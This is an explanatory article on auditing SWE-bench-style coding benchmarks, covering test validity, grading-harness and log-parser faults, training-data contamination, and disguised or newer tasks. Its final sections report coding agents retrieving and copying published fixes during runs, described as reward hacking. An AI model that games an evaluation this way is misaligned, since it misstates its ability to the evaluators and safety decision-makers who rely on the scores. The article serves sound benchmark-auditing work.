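# How to check whether a coding-agent benchmark is rigorous: audits and corrections of SWE-bench-style tests

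## What a SWE-bench score measures and how it can be wrong

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write software. Each task gives the system a real bug report or feature request from an open-source program, along with the program's code at the time, and the system has to fix the bug or add the feature. A task counts as solved if the changed code passes tests that the system never sees, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best language model tested solved 1.96% of the tasks. Scores have since risen steeply. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.4% for the best system on a repaired version of a harder successor.

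Benchmarks like SWE-bench score coding agents, which are language models that work in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until they submit a result. A program then runs the tests and records a pass or a fail, usually without anyone reading the agent's code. The score is therefore right only where the test results accurately reflect what that code does.

### From an issue to a graded task

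Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores each project's files and their full history of changes in a repository. A user who finds a bug can report it there by opening an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers merge if they approve. Many pull requests also add tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with an expected value. A benchmark can therefore use the issue as a task, the pull request's code changes as a reference solution, and its tests to grade other solutions.

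Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, among them the web framework Django and the algebra system SymPy. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and touched a test file, which left 11,407. They then split the changes in each by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in the path became the hidden tests. The rest became the reference patch, the human-written fix that the task treats as correct. (A patch is a list of lines to add and remove.)

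To test each candidate task, SWE-bench's creators ran the hidden tests on the old code twice, first without the reference patch and then with it. At least one test had to fail the first time and pass the second. They threw out candidates that would not install or run, and those whose first log showed an import or attribute error. Such an error suggests that the tests use a name that only the reference patch introduces, which nobody could guess from the issue. After all these steps, 2,294 tasks remained. The screen for these errors missed some cases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the code checker pylint whose tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentions.

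The two runs also sort the tests into two types. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they check the fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check that a patch hasn't broken anything else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so on a typical task a single test checks whether the agent has resolved the issue.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the pull request, but not the hidden tests, the reference patch or the developers' discussion of the fix. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI documents its own runs, the model works in a Linux container (a sealed-off environment) without network access. It has a command line, file-editing tools and a limited number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The prompt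 also instructs the model not to modify the tests, because if it renamed a method and changed the tests to match, for example, sound code could fail the original tests.

The grading software, called the harness, resets the repository to its starting commit (a saved state of the code), installs it, and adds the hidden tests and the agent's patch. It then runs the tests and reads each result from the log. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the log counts as failed. The resolve rate is the share of tasks solved.

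### One small task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a task from SymPy that shows each step from bug report to test. SymPy's `kernS` function turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashes because the function uses a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. The pull request that fixed the bug added one line to a test to check that the result for that text equals the expression `2*x/(x-1)`.

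On the old code, the call crashes and the test fails. With the reference patch, the two sides of the assertion agree and the test passes, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. Suppose an agent reads the report, finds the path through the function on which `kern` never gets a value, and fixes it. The harness applies the agent's patch to the old code, the new assertion holds, and the older tests still pass, so the harness marks the issue "solved". The new assertion would have failed if the patch had stopped the crash but returned the wrong expression, and a pass-to-pass test might have failed if the patch had broken something else in SymPy.

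A reviewer OpenAI hired gave this test the best possible mark, noting that it would cover all possible solutions. Any real fix would pass, but so would a patch that looked for the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, returned the expected expression, and left the crash in place for every similar formula.

### The standard for a valid task

Dan and colleagues give a standard that covers both sides of this example. A task is valid when every patch that satisfies the instruction passes, and every patch that does not satisfy it fails. Write S(p) for "patch p satisfies the instruction" and T(p) for "patch p passes the hidden tests". The task is valid if S(p) ⇔ T(p) for every possible p, and there are two ways to break that equivalence:

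- S(p) holds and T(p) does not. This is a false failure: the patch does what the task requires and the harness marks it wrong. Overly strict tests, which check details that the instruction does not require, are one cause.
- T(p) holds and S(p) does not. This is a false pass: the harness marks the patch correct although it does not do what the task requires. The usual cause is weak tests, which leave part of the required behavior unchecked.

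Papers in the field often use "false negative" for the false failure and "false positive" for the false pass.

A scikit-learn task that OpenAI discusses in its 2024 post produces false failures. A user of this machine-learning library noticed that one function ignores its `copy` parameter and asked whether he was missing something. Making the parameter work would be a natural fix, but the developers decided to retire it. The hidden test therefore requires a deprecation warning with an exact message, including version numbers, that they settled on in a discussion the agent cannot read.

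*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false pass on a Django task. The issue asks for Django to supply the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line client through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the reference patch first converts the password to text. The hidden test tries only the password `secret`, which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 agent patches that pass without the conversion.

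The Django case also shows that S(p) is a judgment about what a text asks for. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention passwords of any other type, so calling the 25 patches wrong assumes that the request implicitly includes handling them. Someone who reads the issue more literally could call a test for numeric passwords too strict. The vaguer the text, the less the tests alone can establish whether a patch is correct. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) therefore assesses the clarity of the description separately from the adequacy of the tests.

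Many grades are right. Jimenez and colleagues, for example, describe a task in which a model had to make Sphinx, a documentation generator, format one kind of section correctly when a certain setting is on. The model's patch behaved as if the setting were always on, so it failed a test with the setting off.

The effect of wrong grades on the total is simple arithmetic. Take all runs, a run being one attempt by one agent at one task. Let C be the share that end in a patch satisfying the instruction, F the share that are false failures and P the share that are false passes. The reported resolve rate is

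R = C − F + P.

False passes and false failures offset each other, so a total can be about right even when many of the individual grades are wrong. The total also limits each error, since P cannot exceed R and F cannot exceed 1 − R. An agent with a low score can have only a few false passes but many false failures, and the reverse is true for an agent with a high score.

An agent that finds the published fix and copies it submits a correct patch and gets a correct grade, but it has not shown that it can repair software. The accounting above does not include this kind of error. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity means that a positive grade coincides with success at the task, which is the equivalence above. Task validity means that an agent can succeed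 if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Copying violates task validity but not outcome validity, so improving the tests will not reveal it.

### Why tests for one patch need not fit the others

The way Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark guarantees only two correct verdicts, that the unchanged code fails and that the reference patch passes. Nobody tested other patches when the task was made, so the verdicts on them depend on how well the developer's tests generalize.

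Developers write a pull request's tests to show reviewers that this particular change works and to catch later regressions, so they have no reason to make the tests fit other solutions. They already know the function names, error messages and chosen behavior, and may write any of these into the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, gives this as the reason such tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues argue that tests written for one patch can also be too lenient, because they may never run some of the code the change affects, or may run it and accept a wrong result.

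Software researchers call the underlying difficulty the test oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever decides which output is right for a given input. A formula can do this for a program that squares numbers, but a web framework usually has no such formula, so someone has to know what it should do. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares a real oracle D with an imagined ground truth G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D ⇒ G), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G ⇒ D). An unsound oracle can pass wrong patches, and an incomplete one can fail correct patches. The paper adds that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that G is unattainable in all but trivial cases.

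The validity standard is therefore an ideal that real tasks approach to different degrees, and an audit estimates how far they fall short. The audit also needs a substitute for G, usually the judgment of experienced engineers, who can disagree.

Researchers in automatic program repair found false passes long before language models wrote patches. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published results of three repair systems. Most of the patches produced wrong outputs on the test inputs but had been accepted because of errors in the evaluation software, and the overwhelming majority were not correct. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives the three systems an overfitting rate of 92% to 98%, meaning that share of patches passed the tests without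 being a good general fix. Those figures do not apply to SWE-bench, because the older systems searched for any patch that satisfied tests they could run, while a SWE-bench agent works from a description and does not see the tests that grade it.

### SWE-bench Verified and what its reviewers looked for

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it selected with the benchmark's creators. It had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task. Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, reviewers scored from 0 to 3 whether the issue was specified well enough for a meaningful attempt and whether the tests were scoped so that all reasonable solutions should pass. They also estimated how long a fix would take an experienced engineer. A task was removed if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scored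 question.

Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified description and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other defects, then drew the final 500 from the rest, keeping as many of the harder ones as it could. It conceded that the rule was probably too strict. With the best software around it, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the final 500. Easier tasks may partly explain the higher score, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the review removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty rather than just removing hard ones.

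The questionnaire's section on tests is headed "False Negatives", and no scored question covers the possibility that a wrong patch could pass. Reviewers could report that only under a catch-all item for other major problems. "Human-validated" thus meant that people had checked whether correct patches pass the tests (S(p) implies T(p)) but had barely examined the converse.

OpenAI had reasons for the choice. It wanted to know whether its models were approaching risky levels of autonomy, and for that purpose underestimating their ability is the more dangerous error. Its own testing had also found tasks that seemed impossible. Scores at the time supported the choice too. The best agents solved 20% of SWE-bench, so at most 20% of the tasks could be false passes, while up to 80% could be false failures. By February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%, so up to 80.9% could be false passes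 and at most 19.1% could be false failures.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder than SWE-bench and less likely to have appeared in models' training data. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Most published scores come from the 731 public tasks, which are drawn from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The other 1,134 tasks are private, and 276 of them come from startups' code. Reference patches average 107 lines across about four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench.

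Larger changes leave more for an agent to guess, so Deng and colleagues rewrote the instructions. Each task has a problem statement, a list of requirements written with reference to the hidden tests and, where needed, an interface section that names the functions and classes the tests will call. They ran the tests several times on the reference patch to remove unstable ones, and human reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. Most of these steps again guard against false failures. Dropping a test, for example, can change a result only from fail to pass.

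OpenAI's audits in 2026 found many defective tasks that earlier screening had missed in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of Pro's 731 public tasks.

### What depends on the scores

Engineers use SWE-bench scores to choose a model, and AI laboratories also use them in safety decisions. In 2024, SWE-bench was one of several evaluations OpenAI used to judge whether a model posed a "Medium" autonomy risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy for tracking whether its models are becoming dangerous. A model that fails broken tasks can appear to be below a risk threshold it has in fact reached, and a model whose wrong solutions pass the tests can appear fit for work it does badly. In February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in a July post, which estimated that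 about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. The post said that coding evaluations inform OpenAI's deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed ones can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

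## Checking the grading harness and the test environment

A grade can be wrong even when the tests are good if the harness installs the program incorrectly, runs the wrong tests or misreads the log. Auditors should look for these faults first because they can distort every later measurement. Auditors can find many of them easily by submitting work whose correct grade is already known.

### Reference patches and empty patches

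The reference patch must pass its task's tests. A failure points to a fault in the environment or the harness, such as a missing library or a test listed under the wrong name. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the reference patch failed because a data file that the tests read had lost its Windows-style line endings, which Dan and colleagues restored. Running the reference patch can't reveal overly strict or weak tests, because it covers only the patch that the tests were written for.

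An empty patch, which leaves the code unchanged, must fail. If it passes, either the fail-to-pass tests already pass on the old code or the harness reports success regardless of the test results. But a harness that can't run the tests also rejects the empty patch, so this check means little unless the reference patch passes on the same machine. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the empty patch fails and the reference patch passes for all 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

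Patches that are wrong in a known way test a grading harness more thoroughly than an empty patch does. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make whole programs run faster, describes 14 prepared solutions, eight of them deliberately invalid. Every valid solution passed, and each invalid one failed the check it violated. Four of the invalid ones passed tests of single components and failed only when the whole application ran. These controls don't show whether the harness would catch kinds of mistakes that weren't included.

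### Repeated grading

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others on the same code. Common causes are timing, memory limits and network access. An auditor can find flaky tests by grading the same patch several times and checking whether the verdict changes. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests agents on a networked game engine, reports that a second grading of all 1,210 submissions reproduced every verdict.

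Outside benchmarks, results are often unstable when developers suspect they are. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a study by Ge and Zhang of automated builds in 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran 3.2% of builds on the same code, and about 68% of those builds changed their outcome. Developers chose which builds to rerun, so the 68% doesn't apply to builds in general.

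Auditors also need a rule for resolving conflicting grades of the same patch. Dan and colleagues graded each patch once in the agent's own container and once in a fresh one. If the two grades differed, they graded the patch twice more in fresh containers and took the majority of the three fresh grades. Jarmak warns against rerunning the tests until they pass and not recording the attempts, because that accepts patches that passed by luck.

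Grading the same patch repeatedly misses any fault that produces the same wrong answer every time. Running the agent again produces a new patch, which mixes the agent's variation with the grader's. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, has a page comparing its version of SWE-bench Verified with the official one. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 56.3% on the official harness and an average of 54.5% over three runs on Harbor. Jarmak cites an analysis of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a 1.8-point gap is little evidence of whether the two harnesses disagree. Grading one set of patches on both would test this directly.

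The Harbor comparison covered 499 tasks. Its developers left out one scikit-learn task because it gave recurring outlier results on one hosting provider.

### The do-nothing agent

An agent that does no useful work must score zero. Running this null agent tests every step from instruction to score, including any rule for partial credit. Unchanged code already passes the pass-to-pass tests, so a benchmark that gave credit for each passing test would give a null agent about 98% on the median SWE-bench task (51 of 52 tests). SWE-bench avoids this by requiring every test to pass.

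Jarmak ran a null agent, which only repeated each instruction back, on every gradeable task in a large benchmark for business software work. Some graders gave it credit, and one gave it full marks because its checker searched for words that already appeared in the prompt. She does not report how many graders gave credit, so her result shows that the fault occurs but not how often. The risk is greater where a checker searches text than where tests run code.

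A null agent won't reveal weak tests. Nor will it reveal that an agent could tamper with the test environment, since it never tries.

### How the harness turns a log into a grade

The harness usually gets its results by reading text. As the tests run, they print a log, and a short program called a parser searches it for patterns that mark a test's name and result. SWE-bench's *Harness API*, documentation that includes the harness's source code, shows the steps:

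1. The harness looks for messages that the patch did not apply or that the tests timed out. If it finds one, the task counts as unsolved.
2. It cuts out the text between two markers that show where the test output starts and ends.
3. The parser for that repository turns this text into a table of test names and results.
4. The harness looks up each fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the table to decide the grade.

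Comments in the code describe several ways this process could produce a false pass and the guards that now prevent them. For example, if a patch caused every fail-to-pass test to be skipped, the harness could end up with no fail-to-pass results, which it scored as complete success. It now counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as failed.

The harness also guards against patches that print their own "PASSED" lines into the log. It compares the log with the test command's exit status, a number that is normally zero only if everything passed, and rejects a run if the status is nonzero but the log reports no failure.

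For six JavaScript projects, a test missing from the table counts as passed, the reverse of the usual rule, because their parsers record only failures. If the browser that runs the tests failed to start, the parser would record no failures and the task would look solved. The harness now requires some sign that the tests ran. Submitting an empty patch on a machine with a broken browser would have exposed this fault, because the patch would have passed.

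### A test name spread over two lines

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found a parser fault that affected more than half the tasks they examined. Their example is the Django task `django__django-13710`, whose log contains these lines:

```
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

Both lines belong to one test. The first gives the test's name, and the second gives a short description followed by the result. The original parser handles each line separately. It skips the first line because that line has no result. On the second, it removes the ending " ... ok" and records the remaining text, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a passing test.

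SWE-bench had used the same kind of parsing to build the list of tests stored with each task, so "Regression for #9362" also appears in this task's pass-to-pass list. When the harness grades the reference patch, it finds the same wrong name in both the list and the parsed test output and reports a pass, so the reference-patch check can't reveal the error.

If the parser records a test's description as its name, the grade can still be wrong, because the parser keeps only one result per name and two tests can share a description. When the earlier test fails and the later one passes, the pass overwrites the failure.

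Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote a parser that checks whether the text before " ... ok" has the form of a Django test name, meaning an identifier followed by a location in parentheses. If it doesn't, the parser searches backward line by line until it finds text that does. They then corrected the stored test lists in two subsets of SWE-bench, Verified and Lite. The corrections changed 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified and 164 of the 300 in Lite, which consists of relatively self-contained bug fixes. Most of the changed tasks came from Django and SymPy. They counted 55 misread pass-to-pass tests in one Verified task.

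With the new parser and lists, they found 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that the old harness had wrongly marked as passing. They found others with newly generated tests. Both numbers are small shares of all passing patches. On Lite, the scores of the 44 agents on the leaderboard add up to about 3,450 passing patches, so the 64 are just under 2%. The fault affected the test lists of half the tasks but changed few verdicts, probably because most misread names still matched each other.

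### Faults in SWE-Bench Pro's grading software

Harness and environment defects were the most common kind of problem that Dan and colleagues found in SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired or removed 480 tasks and attribute 247 of those changes to a defect in the verifier (their word for the harness) or the environment. Of those 247 tasks, they repaired 228 and discarded 19. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files. The other five needed an extra fact in the instruction, such as the lack of network access or the exact version of a library. Some of the changes to grading files may never have affected a result, so 228 is not a count of wrong grades.

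Many of the faults came from running too much at once:

- **Whole repositories.** In the four repositories written in Go, the harness tested the entire repository when it needed only the packages with the graded tests. Some runs ran out of memory or time as a result. Dan and colleagues narrowed the tests on 253 tasks.
- **Too many workers.** A tool that runs Python tests in parallel chose its own number of worker processes. It started up to 128 of them for small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran". The repaired harness allows four.

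The parsing and the test lists also had faults. On 47 tasks, the parser for the JavaScript test tool Jest assigned tests to the wrong file and dropped failures. A dropped failure can let a wrong patch pass, whereas a crash or a timeout makes a correct patch fail. In 16 of the discarded tasks, the fail-to-pass list named a whole test file instead of individual tests, so any unrelated or flaky failure in that file would fail a correct patch.

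Some faults appeared only after an agent had worked in the repository. Python saves compiled copies of source files and reuses a copy if the source file's size and timestamp still match. Some agents had used Git to set their changes aside and then restore them, which could leave a compiled copy of the old code that still passed this check. The harness then tested the old code instead of the agent's fix. In 13 other runs, the agent had rebuilt a component using a version of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, that differed from the grader's. The grader crashed, and the runs counted as failures.

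### A correct patch that the harness could not grade

One SWE-Bench Pro task comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The task is to replace the setting `tracing.jaeger.enabled` with a more general group of tracing settings. Flipt's tests read a sample configuration file, `advanced.yml`, that uses every option. A correct patch must also update that file, because it still contains the old setting.

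Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 made the change and updated `advanced.yml`. The harness then tried to add the hidden tests, which are stored as a separate patch that also edits that file, at line 28. A patch lists the existing lines at each place it edits, and the agent had already changed those lines. The harness had restored the test code to its original state but, by design, had not restored this file, so the patch did not apply. No test ran, and the harness marked the task as failed.

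The repaired harness first restores every file that the hidden test patch changes. When Dan and colleagues used it to grade the same agent's patch again, the hidden test patch applied, all eight tests passed, and the task counted as solved. The instruction, the tests and the agent's code had not changed. The old harness had lost 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because the hidden test patch failed to apply, and the repaired one lost none.

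None of the four checks would have caught this fault. The developers' own change to `advanced.yml` is in the hidden test patch, so the reference patch doesn't conflict with it. The empty patch and the null agent don't change the file, and they fail, as they should. Repeated grading gives the same wrong answer. The log, however, recorded that the test patch had failed to apply, so an auditor should also read the logs of failed runs and confirm that the tests actually ran.

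### Failures of the environment

Jarmak recommends recording such runs separately. If the harness can't show that it ran the right tests on the right patch, the result should be "indeterminate", and the operator should repeat the grading. She also suggests checking that the expected number of tests ran, not just that the exit status was zero, because some test programs return zero after finding no tests to run.

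SWE-bench takes a more limited approach. When a run leaves no readable results, its harness searches the logs for signs of problems such as a lack of memory or an unreachable network, and flags the run, but the task still counts as unsolved. This stops anyone from raising a score by dropping inconvenient tasks, but a broken machine can lower a good agent's score.

Rules for rerunning tasks can also bias a score. In an experiment comparing agent software, Dan and colleagues reran runs that had hit the time limit or an infrastructure fault without passing, but never reran a pass. This rule can only raise a score, but it is less of a problem for comparisons between the systems because it was applied to all of them.

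Another option is to leave out tasks that don't work. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Typically, the tests need network access or an old version of a program conflicts with the libraries specified for it. The fault often depends on the machine, since at least one run on a separate SWE-bench leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16. OpenAI likewise tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500.

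Leaving out these tasks usually changes a score little. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 mini's score on that leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other task and none of the 16. By the same calculation, leaving out 23 tasks, as OpenAI did, could raise a score by up to 4.6 points.

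## Checking whether the agent already had the answer

A harness that works perfectly still gives full credit to an agent that copied the fix. Most of these tasks come from public projects whose developers fixed the bug long ago, so the solution is usually available somewhere. It can reach the agent in three ways:

- The model saw the fix during training. Auditors test for this by asking the model to reproduce it, by disguising the task, or by switching to tasks newer than the model.
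- The agent found the fix during the run. Evaluators can close off the places where it might look, and can read the log of what it did.
- The problem statement gives the fix away. Someone has to compare the statement with the reference patch.

In any of these cases, the agent may have broken no explicit rule. The US standards agency NIST argued in late 2025 that what matters for measurement is whether a solution goes against the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. Such solutions also disadvantage models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

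Problem statements are the easiest to check because the auditor needs only the task itself. The SWE-Bench+ audit of 2024 found the solution in the issue text or comments for about a third of passing patches. Dan and colleagues rewrote 18 instructions that gave away details of the solution or the tests. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reported a smaller hint, the path of a file that needs changing, in 135 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Real bug reports often name the file, so this hint is not necessarily a defect.

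### Asking models to reproduce the fixes

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination, meaning exposure to benchmark problems or solutions during training, in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In OpenAI's example, a Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. The code it was editing did not have the parameter yet, so this information probably came from its training data.

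In that case, recall made up for a defect in the task. A model without the same information could write a reasonable fix and still fail. Overly strict tests therefore favor contaminated models, and repairing the tests would remove part of that advantage.

In February 2026 OpenAI published a test of whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview were contaminated with SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference patch and tests, then questioned each model over 15 turns and could change its approach based on earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained and labeled the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5's questions could have revealed the solution, a second judge checked the strong cases for such leaks.

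All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions. The examples OpenAI published are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task ID, produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.
- GPT-5.2, given part of one sentence from an issue about missing usernames, produced the exact condition that the developers had added. The condition also covers missing passwords, which the hint did not mention.
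- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. But the reference patch deletes those lines, so any agent working on the task could read them in the repository. The answer is good evidence that the model had seen the project's source code and weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model could reproduce, so the probe shows that exposure occurred but not how widespread it was. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference patch word for word.

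Liang and colleagues had reported similar signs in 2025. They gave each model only an issue and the name of its repository, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 59% of 217 newer issues from SWE-bench's own repositories, and 55% of 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas. (These figures come from the paper's chart; its text gives slightly different ranges.) When the researchers removed issues that mention file paths or import statements, o3's results were 70%, 50% and 47%, so those hints do not explain the gap.

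Prior exposure to the answers may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI chose the tasks in Verified partly for their clear descriptions, which may make the right file easier to guess. But o3 also scored 69% on 200 SWE-bench tasks from outside Verified, which OpenAI had not selected for clarity, and that is ten points higher than its score on newer issues from the same projects.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the reference patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's code also appear in the reference code. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects.

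### What recall shows about a score

A model that can reproduce a fix has probably seen it, but it might have solved the task anyway. Recall tests can also produce false positives and false negatives. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a study of text-completion tests, cites findings that models can complete passages word for word even when they never trained on them. It also cites evidence that brief later training can hide contamination, so a model that reproduces nothing may still have seen the tasks.

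In a third test, Liang and colleagues gave models the lines just before each change and counted the tasks where a model reproduced at least one changed block exactly. The rate ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. However, models could also match a block by guessing it when the code is predictable. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so they had no measure of how often models would guess such blocks in code they had not seen.

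In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on scores by disguising the tasks. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the fix without changing its behavior. To check the last two changes, they confirmed that the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed.

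On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's resolve rate from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rate fell by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

Most of the drop came from the new names, which alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. This suggests that the models benefit from general knowledge of the projects, not only from recalling particular fixes. A developer who knows Django well would also slow down if every class had a new name. On one Django task, an agent submitted the same patch for both versions but took 217 actions on the disguised version, compared with 37 on the original.

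Chen and colleagues also checked whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because 19 is a small number. On Verified, the model had lost about a quarter of its passes when tasks were disguised. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

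Signs of recall were far more common than passes lost to the disguise. In a separate exercise, experts revealed each issue to the models piece by piece and looked for details that the models could not have taken from the prompt. For every model, they found clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recall of the patch or tests on more than 18%. An auditor therefore cannot correct a score by subtracting the recalled tasks. Disguising the tasks gives a better estimate of how much recall affects the score, although a model may still recognize a disguised task.

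Auditors can also look for signs of copying in the agents' patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes restructuring code and writing tests, compared passing patches with the reference patches and found too little similarity for word-for-word copying, though this does not rule out contamination. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes running a model in several isolated sessions and treating identical answers as a sign of memorization. Both methods work better on large changes, since a one-line bug may have only one natural fix.

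Developers can also exclude tasks their model may have memorized. According to *SWE Atlas*, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it checked three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorization and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

### Using newer tasks

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live continuously collect new issues, so evaluators can choose tasks created after a model's release, whose fixes the model cannot have trained on. Chen and colleagues took their 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set.

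Benchmarks built from new issues have been described as limited in scale and in the types of issues they cover. Small sets give imprecise scores. With 110 tasks, a resolve rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The tasks also have to change as new models appear, and a different set may be easier or harder, so scores from different months are difficult to compare. Using new issues from a well-known project also doesn't remove a model's general familiarity with that project.

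Private tasks stay unseen for longer, but outsiders cannot inspect their tests. For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends putting tasks behind a password and adding canary strings, unique markers that let model developers filter the files out of training data. NIST suggests that benchmark developers consider giving out solutions only on request.

None of this prevents an agent from finding a fix during the run. Even a task from last month has a published solution if the project's developers have merged the fix.

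### Solutions found during the run

While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site that hosted the solutions, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

That comparison starts from tasks the model had passed, so chance variation between runs could only lower the number. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate 2026 repair of the same benchmark, measures changes in both directions. Dan and colleagues report that blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If blocking had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. The difference of 171 is far too large to be chance, and would be about 23 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark.

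In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined the same problem at Cursor, which makes coding software and the model Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read the logs of 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being told which had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. Jain then reran several models with the repository's history removed and most network access blocked.

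| Benchmark | Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The auditor attributed about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points on SWE-Bench Pro to retrieved fixes, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model worked without them. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks on its own. Dan and colleagues' figures are similar, with about two-thirds of the copied results still passing. Counting retrieved solutions therefore overstates their effect on a score, and the evaluator has to rerun the tasks without them to measure it.

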